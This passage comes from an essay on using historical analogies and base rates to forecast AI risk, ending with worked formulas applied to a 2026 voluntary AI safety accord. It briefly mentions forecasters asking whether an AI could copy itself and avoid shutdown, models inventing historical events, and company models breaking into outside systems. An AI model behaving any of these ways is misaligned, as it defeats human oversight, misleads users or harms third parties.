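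Some of these disputes disappear when both sides state their claims precisely. Electricity may be a good class for predicting how fast businesses adopt AI, and the spread of humans may be a better one for predicting what would happen if AI systems became both uncontrollable and more capable than people. Someone could accept both analogies. When two classes apply to the same question but give different rates, an honest forecaster reports both rates.

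### Counting sudden jumps in technology

If AI improves abruptly, people will have less time to prepare. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts tried to find out how often technologies jump ahead of their previous trend. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Say a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If it is now 800, it has gained 200 units, or a hundred years' worth, in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

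The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. They called a jump *large* if it was at least 100 years and *robust* if they judged it clearly outside the earlier trend. Twenty trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and twelve had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused these large, robust jumps, from the Pyramid of Djoser in ancient Egypt to the first nuclear weapons.

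Unlike Miller's catalogue, the study also reports cases without large jumps. Eighteen trends had no jump of even ten years. They included the strength of chess programs and deaths from syphilis, where the researchers had thought penicillin might have caused one. A 2012 breakthrough in image recognition did not produce a jump either, although two AI trends are too few to conclude much from about AI.

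The sample still leans towards jumps. The researchers picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps and, according to *Discover* magazine, offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. AI Impacts acknowledges this and treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists a more random sample of trends among the open questions. One way to get such a sample would be to use every series in a published collection of technical records, including the unremarkable ones.

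The size of a jump also depends on the measure and the assumed trend. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but the researchers found no clear jump in energy per dollar. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes had been growing steadily or exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if growth had been accelerating towards a limit, as the data suggest. Four of the ten big events came from three measures of speed across the Atlantic. One commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, an essay that draws on the same research, objected to people picking a time window and a measure "in order to fit a narrative".

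The same data also yield very different base rates. Twelve of 38 trends, or 32 percent, had a large, robust jump at some point in their history. Yet the average trend had only 0.001 such jumps a year, or about a 1 percent chance per decade. Someone who expects a sudden leap in AI could quote the first figure and a sceptic the second, both accurately. The yearly figure is better suited to a forecast about the next ten years, but it may be too low for a modern technology because most of the recorded jumps came after 1800.

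### A procedure for choosing cases

Suppose we want to know how often scientists' warnings about a technology prove right. The following steps would have prevented most of the problems described above.

1. Write the inclusion rule before looking up how any case ended. It might admit "every product or activity that at least ten scientists in the relevant field publicly warned, between 1900 and 2000, would kill more than 1,000 people unless governments restricted it". The numbers are arbitrary, but everyone can see them.
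2. Search sources that do not sort cases by outcome. The back issues of a scientific journal are better than a book about scares or a report on ignored warnings.
3. Invite people who expect the opposite answer to nominate cases and to criticise the rule.
4. Keep a list of the cases left out, with the reason for each. In the climate study, a reader would want to see why 45 of the 71 proposals failed.
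5. Define the outcome codes in writing, including what to do when precautions may have prevented the harm. Have at least one person from each side code the cases separately, and publish their disagreements.
6. Report the rate under each serious rival rule and coding, as in the table above.

Fixing the rule in advance gives less protection in history than in an experiment. An experimenter does not know the results yet, but anyone who drafts a rule about dangerous products already knows how asbestos turned out and can shape the rule to include or exclude it. This makes the third and fifth steps especially important. Green and Armstrong asked their opponents for cases but did the coding themselves, and the study's worst errors were in the coding.

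The procedure is also slow. Someone who needs a quick judgment can at least look for three or four cases that fit the same description at the outset but ended differently. If an honest search finds none, the original case deserves somewhat more weight.

### Asking a language model for cases

Language models make it much easier to search for cases, and they can suggest events from places and periods the user knows nothing about. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Past Meets Present*, had models find historical analogies for given events, and history annotators ranked some of the results. Models generally scored higher on an automatic metric when they proposed events freely than when they chose from a fixed collection.

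The models also made mistakes that May would have recognised in politicians. Some of the events they proposed had never happened, so the researchers had to check candidates against Wikipedia. Others had little in common with the original event beyond a country or a person. When the researchers let a model reject its own candidates and try again, it did so only about 10 percent of the time. The main tests used GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 3.1, which are far weaker than current models, so invented events are probably rarer now.

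Another of their findings is more likely to persist, because it comes from the wording of the request. The researchers described the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 in two ways. When they described protesters defending the constitution, the model returned the storming of the Bastille. When they described rioters attacking democracy, it returned the Reichstag fire, which the Nazis used as a pretext for seizing emergency powers. Asking for precedents for "a reckless race to build superintelligence" similarly does much to determine the answer.

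The researchers' automatic score for a good analogy weights a similar result four times as heavily as a similar topic. That makes sense for explaining a past event, but it creates a problem for forecasting. Nobody knows the result of advanced AI yet, so a model that looks for cases with a matching result has to assume one, which is selection on the outcome again.

Miller wrote his catalogue with extensive help from AI, and a model asked for cases in which a pattern did harm will supply harmful ones. It is better to give the model the inclusion rule without the conclusion and request every case that fits. It also helps to repeat the request with a description of AI that each side of the debate would accept, pool the two lists, and look up every event.

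## Checking for motivated reasoning

Green and Armstrong asked their opponents for cases, but most of their own coding errors favoured what they already believed about global warming. People can still reason towards the answer they want even when the rule for choosing cases is fair. In the fourth step of the check, we therefore ask how people came to cite a precedent and whether they would have judged it the same way if it had supported the opposite conclusion.

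### Do analogies shape decisions or decorate them?

Some people choose a precedent only after they have made up their minds. Refuting it will not change their view, because their view never depended on it. Political scientists disagree about how often this happens in foreign policy.

In January 1991, the US Congress debated whether to let President George H. W. Bush use force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Arguments over the war were largely about whether the Second World War or Vietnam was the better comparison, according to *Historical analogies, generational effects, and attitudes toward war*, which used national survey data. In *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, Taylor and Rourke (1995) tested whether the Munich and Vietnam analogies had influenced members' decisions. They concluded that the analogies were mostly "post-hoc justifications for policy choices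 determined by ideology and partisanship" (quoted by the political scientists David and Prémont).

The vote makes this easy to believe. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, the House approved the use of force by 250 to 183. All but three of the 167 Republicans who voted were in favour, compared with 86 of the 265 Democrats. Someone who knew only the members' parties could have predicted about four in five votes correctly.

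But ideology and analogy are hard to separate. A member who was a student in 1968 may have come to distrust all military interventions because of Vietnam. That distrust is now part of the member's ideology, so anyone who holds ideology constant in a comparison will attribute the analogy's earlier effect to ideology.

Khong's evidence that the Korean analogy shaped the escalation in Vietnam suggests the opposite. Both findings could be right. Congress had to vote yes or no on a question that divided the parties, while Johnson's advisers had to choose among several ways of fighting or leaving. Party loyalty could not settle how many troops to send or which targets to bomb.

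Another way to look for decoration is to find crises in which leaders could have used an analogy and didn't. Historians Against the War's *The Munich Analogy and the Persian Gulf War* points out that President Eisenhower avoided the Munich analogy in 1956, when the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising, and asks whether presidents invoked Munich only to justify interventions they already wanted. The suspicion is fair, but Eisenhower may simply have noticed a critical difference between the two cases. Resisting the Soviet Union in Hungary could have started a nuclear war, which was not a danger in 1938.

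### Experts who protect their theories

Philip Tetlock's *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999) reports a series of studies in which specialists in world politics mostly did not follow the evidence, although scholars might seem freer to do so than politicians, who have to win votes.

The psychologist Tetlock began with counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if some event had gone differently. For example, he asked experts whether the Soviet Union would have become milder if the Communist Party had removed Stalin in the 1920s. Conservatives, who tended to blame the Soviet system, found this less plausible than liberals did. Nobody can test such a claim, so the experts had to rely on their theories, and their answers matched their politics.

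He then ran experiments in which experts imagined that researchers had found new documents in the archives. He varied whether the documents supported or contradicted each expert's view of history. Experts were more sceptical of the research when they disliked what it showed.

In the remaining studies, experts made forecasts about subjects such as the future of the Soviet Union and South Africa, and Tetlock questioned them again once the outcomes were known. Those who had been wrong kept most of their confidence in the theory behind their forecast. They said that the predicted event had almost happened or would still happen, that an unforeseeable shock had intervened, or that politics is too unpredictable for one failure to mean much.

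It can be reasonable to defend a theory against contrary evidence. A physicist should doubt a report of a perpetual motion machine before doubting physics, and forecasters do sometimes have bad luck. But people apply these defenses unevenly. In *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, Tetlock (1998) reports that experts rejected claims that history had nearly gone another way when those claims threatened their theories, but accepted similar claims that let them call their own failed forecasts almost right. Both tendencies were stronger among experts who scored high on a measure of their need for simple, settled answers.

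Arguments about AI often cite near misses. One person cites the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that the world was nearly destroyed, while another cites it as evidence that deterrence worked. How close the world came to war is a counterfactual question, so a critic should ask whether each person treats other near misses the same way.

### Who gains from which precedent

Everyone who argues about AI from history has an interest in some precedents over others.

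| Who | Precedents that suit them | What they may gain | What they risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI companies | The Manhattan Project; electricity | Government support from the first, lighter regulation from the second | A frightening comparison may bring strict rules |
| Governments | The Manhattan Project and the Cold War | Money and powers for a national programme | Blame if the race ends in an accident |
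| Safety campaigners | The European conquests; ignored warnings about leaded petrol | Attention, donations and a sense of doing vital work | Lost credibility if nothing happens |
| Sceptics | Past panics; electricity | A reputation for good sense and, for some, returns on investments | Embarrassment or worse if the danger is real |

An essay in New Left Review argues that technology companies can win military contracts by presenting the race with China as an existential challenge for the United States. Andreessen, who compares fear of AI to past panics, runs a firm that invests in AI companies. These interests can conflict. Some company leaders warn about the technology they sell, which can attract regulation but also makes it sound powerful.

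Status and a sense of purpose can bias people, as money can. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that AI safety advocates are especially open to bias because, if they are right, they may be among the most important people in history. The reader thought that professional forecasters had much less to lose by admitting that the risk was 2 or 3 percent. That is probably true of money and meaning, but forecasters who built their reputations on questions where the world usually changed slowly also have a stake in believing that slow change is the norm.

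Evidence of motivated reasoning doesn't refute an analogy. Ball's legal work for the French government may be why he thought of Dien Bien Phu, but he was right that the French defeat mattered. We learn more from a motive about how someone may have chosen a case than about the case itself. A hotel's brochure shows its best room, so guests can't use the photograph to judge the other rooms. Similarly, if a campaigner would have cited a precedent whether or not it was typical, its appearance in the campaign is no evidence that it is typical. Anyone can still check what happened in the source case and whether its causes are present in AI.

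### Tooze on consoling precedents

A precedent can also appeal to people who have nothing to gain from promoting it. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues that the analogies people favour in frightening times tend to be consoling. Uncertain people turn to history and settle on a story with a reassuring ending, which they often leave unsaid. Fascism lost, for example, and the nuclear arms race did not end in nuclear war. If these stories had truly nightmarish endings, Tooze asks, "would we really be invoking them so light-handedly?"

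Tooze adds that people avoid the worst parts of a story by shifting its focus, for example by talking more about the Manhattan Project than about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Tooze accepts that a consoling story can rally people to a fight they might win, but worries that it leads them to underestimate the danger and how new their situation is.

People in the AI debate don't always choose reassuring analogies. Readers of Kokotajlo's conquistador analogy are meant to identify with the Aztecs, and the title of Garton Ash's essay refers directly to Hiroshima. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a two-month exchange between worried and sceptical forecasters. It reports that people who worry about AI often start from the large mammals that disappeared from most continents after humans arrived, a comparison that puts humanity in the position of the mammoths.

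Tooze also picked the examples, so they are not evidence of how common consoling analogies are. The examples may have tolerable endings only because the historical record cannot include human extinction.

The argument is more useful as a warning about where people stop a story. An account of the Manhattan Project that ends with the successful test in July 1945 leaves out the bombing of two cities the following month. The usual account of Asilomar ends in 1975 and leaves out the secret Soviet weapons programme. Grim stories can also end at a convenient point, as when an account of the Spanish conquest stops at the fall of Tenochtitlan and omits how long other peoples in Mexico went on resisting. A good habit is to follow any precedent for another ten or twenty years and see whether it still supports the same lesson.

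Tooze also objects that today's AI race depends on investors, debt and vast private fortunes, and cites a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. We can test this disanalogy like any other. It weakens an argument that governments could stop AI as easily as they could have stopped the bomb, but it is irrelevant to the claim that rivals will steal secrets. Both points hold whether or not the people who cite the Manhattan Project find the comparison comforting.

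### Four checks and how they fail

The simplest check is to ask whether the writer reached the conclusion before finding the historical case. This is easier to answer if people write down their view, with a probability, before they read about a precedent, as Kokotajlo did before reading Prescott's histories. The check fails if someone looks through ten cases and reports only the one that supports their view. It can also be too harsh, because an earlier conclusion is a problem only if no case could have changed it. Nearly everyone who writes about AI already has an opinion, and scientists routinely test ideas they already believe.

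A better check is to imagine that the historical event had ended the opposite way. Someone who cites Asilomar in favour of an AI pause can ask whether, if the biologists of 1974 had broken their moratorium within a month, they would have accepted this as evidence that AI companies would break one too. If they would have replied that biologists in the 1970s had nothing in common with AI companies, the same reply weakens the lesson they draw from the real event. Similarly, a sceptic who takes comfort from the history of electric lighting can imagine that early lighting had burned down half of New York. If they would have called that irrelevant to software, the fact that it didn't happen shouldn't reassure them.

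People can fool themselves with the reversal test, because it is easy to say they would have judged the reversed case fairly. The test also works only for claims about likelihood. When the claim is only that a disaster is possible, a case that ended badly is stronger evidence than one that ended well, so it is correct to treat them differently.

Experiments suggest that it helps to imagine the historical case ending the other way. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. People who received no special instructions thought the study supporting their side was better and became more extreme in their views. People told to be as fair and unbiased as possible did much the same. The bias largely disappeared in a third group, who had to ask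 themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

Their other experiment was about first impressions. People trying to find out whether a stranger is an extrovert tend to ask questions that invite extroverted answers. Prompting them to think about the opposite personality made their questions more balanced, and again worked better than telling them to be fair. The two experiments had 150 participants in total, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But the result makes sense, because people who already think they are being fair learn nothing from being told to be fair, while the question about the opposite result gives them something specific to do.

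The technique has also worked with experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked car mechanics and dealers to value a used car after hearing someone else's figure. Their valuations moved towards that figure, but less so when they first listed reasons it might be wrong. A vivid precedent may influence a forecast in a similar way.

Considering the opposite can backfire if people find it too hard. In experiments by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), people asked to list ten ways an event could have ended differently saw the real ending as more inevitable than people asked to list only two. They apparently took their difficulty in thinking of ten as a sign that there were few. Someone who checks an AI precedent should therefore look for two or three strong alternatives instead of a long list. Considering the opposite may also make a person who was right to begin with less accurate, if they give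 the other side too much weight.

The last check is to have people rate the similarity of two cases without knowing how the source case ended. Knowing an outcome changes how people see the events before it. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence explains that people absorb this knowledge so quickly and naturally that they are largely unaware of the change. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people read about a little-known war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told an ending, true or false, thought it had been more likely all along and gave more weight to the facts that pointed towards it.

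To use this check, someone describes the source case up to just before the outcome, removes names and dates, and asks raters how closely it matches AI on each supposed cause. It works best for obscure cases. Raters would easily recognise Cortés in a commander who lands in a rich empire with 500 men and some horses, even without his name. The person who writes the description also knows the ending and may emphasise details that fit it, so an opponent should edit the text. After scoring, raters should say whether they recognised the case, so that readers can compare the scores of those who did and those who didn't.

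### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Tetlock and colleagues ran one on AI in April and May 2023, with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term forecasting questions.

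The participants had eight weeks to read, write forecasts, argue online and hold video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or world output below a trillion dollars a year.

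| Estimated chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried participants, median | 25% | 20% |
| Worried participants, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited the political response to AI, since GPT-4 had just come out and governments were starting to pay attention. One lowered theirs after learning more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Counting cases helped a little here, because it made a precedent that seemed to support this person's fears less alarming.

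The groups understood each other well enough to summarise each other's main arguments, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the gap. Differences in their short-term predictions did not explain much of it either. One of the best questions they found was whether testers would show by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair.

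Sceptics and worried participants differed more deeply in their beliefs about how the world usually works. Sceptics tended to assume that it changes slowly, and some mentioned the Y2K computer bug as an earlier fear that came to little. Worried participants reasoned from the fate of less intelligent species. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would end a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while worried participants thought it was that people would go on living safely beside something smarter than they are.

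The small change in forecasts does not prove motivated reasoning, though the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project, raises it as one possible explanation. Comparing the two groups' odds, meaning the probability of catastrophe divided by the probability that it does not happen, shows why. At the start, the median sceptic's odds were 0.001/0.999, or about 0.001, and the median worried participant's were 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33. To move from the first figure to the second, a perfectly rational sceptic would need evidence about 330 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, and two months of discussion could hardly provide that.

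The choice of whom to trust looks more suspicious. Sceptics said the most informative news would be that superforecasters had become worried. The median sceptic would learn nothing from prominent AI safety researchers halving their estimates, though this was among the most informative questions for the worried group. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of new evidence. That is sensible if the trust is deserved, but it lets each group ignore evidence that persuades only the other group.

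The project was small, and the organisers had chosen people because they disagreed, so the gap is weak evidence about opinion in general. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, also recommended many of the worried participants. A modest change of mind is not unusual in such a project. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. About 34 percent reported that their beliefs had shifted, 24 percent that they had not, and 41 percent that it was complicated.

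The two groups were much closer on other questions. The median sceptic saw a 30 percent chance that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being. The median worried participant saw a 40 percent chance. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute report on a survey from May and June 2026, found that both experts and superforecasters thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050.

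Later events have tested the sceptics' assumption that change is slow. All eleven sceptics had taken part in a larger forecasting tournament in 2022, in which participants predicted when AI would reach certain results on four benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress that occurred, and subject experts 24.6 percent. Both groups underestimated the progress, and those who relied more on the usual pace of change did worse. Across all 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, on AI and other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, according to the Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The assumption of slow change has therefore been a poor guide to what AI can do, but benchmark results cannot show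 whether it is also a poor guide to catastrophe.

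## Turning several cases into a probability

A worried participant who told Rosenberg and colleagues that the chance of catastrophe was 25 percent did not have to show how they got that figure from the fate of the mammoths or anything else. Other people could dispute the conclusion but had no arithmetic to examine. In the fifth step of the check, the forecaster lists several past cases, says how much each one counts, and applies a rule that turns them into a probability.

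### The five steps of structured analogies

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004), Green and Armstrong describe the method they later used in their count of environmental alarms. An administrator runs the exercise, and experts supply the cases.

1. **Describe the target.** The administrator writes a short, accurate description, with advice from unbiased experts or from experts with opposing biases, and lists the possible outcomes where feasible.
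2. **Select experts.** There should be at least five, and they should be likely to know of similar situations.
3. **List cases.** Each expert describes as many as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
4. **Rate similarity and match outcomes.** The expert notes likenesses and differences, rates each case from 0 (no similarity) to 10 (high similarity), and says which possible outcome of the target is closest to how the case ended.
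5. **Derive the forecast.** The administrator applies a rule fixed beforehand.

The experts do not make the forecast themselves, because Green and Armstrong assumed that experts have useful knowledge but combine it unreliably. In 22 instances in their tests, experts rated their own analogies and then made a prediction that those analogies did not support.

In one test question, a telecommunications company had made a hostile bid for another at $43 a share. An expert with more than 20 years' experience managing conflicts listed three analogies. A bank takeover, rated 8, pointed to a successful bid at about $43. A merger of government agencies, rated 4, pointed to success at a much higher price. A merger of two facilities, rated 3, pointed to a sale of the mobile phone business alone. Green and Armstrong's rule was to adopt the outcome of the highest-rated analogy, so the forecast was a takeover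 at about $43.

This rule gives an answer but no probability. It would have given the same answer if the expert had rated the other two analogies 7.

### Reference class forecasting

With enough cases, a forecaster can do without similarity ratings. Green and Armstrong retell a story from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo about Kahneman's work on a team designing a school curriculum in Israel. The members' estimates of how long the team would take to prepare a proposal for the education ministry ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the member with the most experience of such projects to think of comparable ones. He recalled that about 40 percent of the teams had given up and that the rest had all taken at least seven years. He also thought the present team was probably below average. The project took eight years.

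The man had known all this when he made his first estimate, but he had been thinking about the team's own plan. Kahneman and Lovallo called a forecast made that way the inside view, and one based on the record of similar projects the outside view.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish expert on large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called *reference class forecasting*. The forecaster picks a class of past projects, records how far each one missed its estimate, and finds where the new project probably falls in that spread. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that about nine in ten of 258 transport projects cost more than planned, and that railways overran by 45 percent on average. In 2004 Flyvbjerg helped the British government use such records to correct its budgets. Under the resulting guidance, a railway estimated at £100 million would need a budget of £140 million for an even chance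 of staying within it, or £157 million for an 80 percent chance.

The railway figures came from 46 projects. With only five, the budget with an 80 percent chance of being enough would depend on the one or two most expensive projects. Most questions about governing advanced AI have closer to five precedents than 46, and those precedents differ from one another much more than railways do. Similarity ratings can help forecasters draw an estimate from so few cases, but they reintroduce the forecasters' own opinions.

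### The formulas

Give each case an outcome of 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The *similarity-weighted share* is the part of the total similarity that belongs to cases where it happened:

share = sum of (similarity × outcome) ÷ sum of similarity

In the takeover example, the first two analogies ended with the bidder buying the whole company. Their ratings add up to 12 out of 15, so the weighted share is 80 percent. This weighting treats a case rated 8 as exactly twice as informative as one rated 4, which the expert probably did not mean.

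A share can also be far too confident. If all three analogies had ended in a takeover, it would be 100 percent. The *small-sample estimate*, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

estimate = (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, two successes in three cases give a probability of 3/5, or 60 percent, and three in three give 80 percent. The rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, the forecaster considers every possible success rate equally likely. It also doesn't account for how similar each case is to the one being forecast.

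The *effective number of cases* shows how many equally weighted cases the ratings amount to:

effective number = (sum of similarity)² ÷ sum of (similarity²)

With ratings of 8, 4 and 3, the effective number of cases is 15² ÷ (8² + 4² + 3²) = 225 ÷ 89, or about 2.5. Three equal ratings would give 3. If one case had nearly all the weight, the figure would be close to 1, however long the list. The formula doesn't account for cases that resemble one another because they share a cause or the same participants.

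Finally, the forecaster updates the result on direct evidence about the target. This is easiest with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the event will happen ÷ chance of the evidence if it will not)

If a takeover has a 60 percent chance of succeeding, the odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Suppose the target company's directors then start selling their houses near headquarters, and this is twice as likely if the takeover is going to succeed as if it is going to fail. The odds double to 3, which is a probability of 75 percent.

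### The question about the White House Accord

Will voluntary safety commitments by AI companies improve their conduct before law replaces them? The target is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

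- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

The Accord creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding, and according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In December the companies agreed to deadlines, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31 each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting. None of these deadlines requires the auditors to finish any work. Wheeler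 (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

"Improve conduct" needs a definition before anyone looks at precedents. Hiring an auditor should not count, because a company can do that without changing anything else. Break-ins are a reasonable thing to measure, because the Accord calls on companies to ensure that their models do not break into outside systems, and Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents before signing. The forecast comes true if independent researchers find that the signatories' models break into outside systems markedly less often, and that the Accord is a likely reason. They would judge the period up to the end of 2028 or the day a federal law makes the controls compulsory, whichever comes first.

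Even this is hard to measure, because better monitoring finds more incidents, and a company whose conduct is improving may report more of them at first. Researchers could compare the signatories with Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, but two companies are a very small comparison group.

### Five precedents

The list includes a case if rival American companies jointly promised to reduce harm to outsiders, no law required the promise, and researchers later examined the companies' conduct. The outcome is 1 if that conduct measurably improved and the promise was a likely reason, and 0 otherwise. The similarity ratings are illustrative and don't come from an expert panel, so readers may want to try their own.

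The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme supplies two of the cases, because its design changed halfway through. The industry's trade association adopted the programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices, but the codes did not specify how far pollution had to fall. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", as quoted in King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

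King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies up to 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity and allowing for the size and type of each plant. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, but members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the study is better evidence that the programme did not help than that it did harm. A more flattering interpretation is also possible, because the whole industry improved faster after 1989, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it.

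Dirtier companies were also more likely to be members, which makes the comparison difficult. If they joined because they found pollution hard to cut, they would have improved slowly anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this in a study of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They predicted whether a plant's owner would join from conditions at its other plants, such as the regulations they faced, because those conditions should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. They found no reduction in pollution due to membership. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to plant size, rose by 7 to 9 percent compared with similar plants. The early programme therefore scores 0.

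It gets a similarity of 6. As with the Accord, companies wanted to repair a shared reputation and could decide for themselves how much to change, but the Accord requires an outside auditor. Congress also didn't wait to see whether the chemical companies would succeed. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, note that it was considering accident-prevention rules at about the time the industry was drafting its own, and that the two sets of rules had much in common.

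After 2002, Responsible Care had outside verification and a system for disciplining members. Andrew King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that these changes seem to have had a positive effect. The outcome is 1, but only just, because King's wording is tentative, he credits his own research with helping to cause the changes, and the article he cites is mainly about a different environmental standard. The similarity is again 6, because the later programme had the outside checks that the Accord promises but also penalties, which the Accord lacks.

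The nuclear industry's precedent is more encouraging. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Power companies responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, accredits training and shares lessons from mishaps. By the end of 1980, every American utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists numerical grades, pressure from other companies and insurance rates among the ways it holds members to account.

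Unplanned automatic shutdowns at U.S. nuclear plants fell from 7.3 per plant in 1980 to almost none in 1997, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body (*U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Performance*, 1998). *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996), an academic study of 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants, also found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell substantially. Most of the fall came after 1985, at plants where the risk had been relatively high. The number of full-scale control-room simulators for training operators rose from 12 to 71 in under a decade.

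It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, was also inspecting plants more closely, demanding better training, and keeping some plants shut for years. The two also worked together. King and Lenox write that INPO twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. INPO scores 1 because its inspections and training probably helped.

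INPO's similarity is 5. Like the utilities, the AI companies are few, and an accident at one could damage them all. But INPO worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant, and the Accord gives nobody that power. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that when a presidential commission considered copying INPO for offshore drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, its co-chairman said any new body would be in addition to strong federal regulation. INPO is therefore a precedent for self-policing alongside legal regulation, while the question here is about the period before such regulation exists.

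Barnett and King note that recreation is among the industries that scholars of self-regulation have studied. In 2000, American ski resorts launched Sustainable Slopes, a voluntary environmental programme with no outside checks or penalties. Jorge Rivera and Peter de Leon found that participating resorts in the western states tended to get lower environmental ratings from outsiders than other resorts did. The case scores 0 for outcome. It scores 3 for similarity because a badly run ski resort does not threaten its whole industry.

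The closest precedent is the set of voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September. Five of the Accord's six signatories took part. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". The executive order that followed is now defunct, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, so for most companies the commitments did not lead to lasting government action. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that they did not specify who would provide it.

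In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies' public behaviour against the promises, and on average the companies earned only a little over half of the available points. These scores measure whether companies kept the promises, not whether the promises changed what they did. The outcome is 0 because there is no measured improvement, but this is the least certain code on the list. The similarity is 8.

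| Case | Similarity (illustrative) | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI companies' commitments, 2023 | 8 | 0 |
| Responsible Care, 1989–2001 | 6 | 0 |
| Responsible Care, from 2002 | 6 | 1 |
| INPO | 5 | 1 |
| Sustainable Slopes | 3 | 0 |

King also praises fishermen at Port Lincoln in Australia, who agreed to catch less and made more money. They are not on the list because they were protecting their own catch rather than outsiders. Including them would also have meant selecting on the outcome, because King chose them as an example of success.

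### Three rules, three answers

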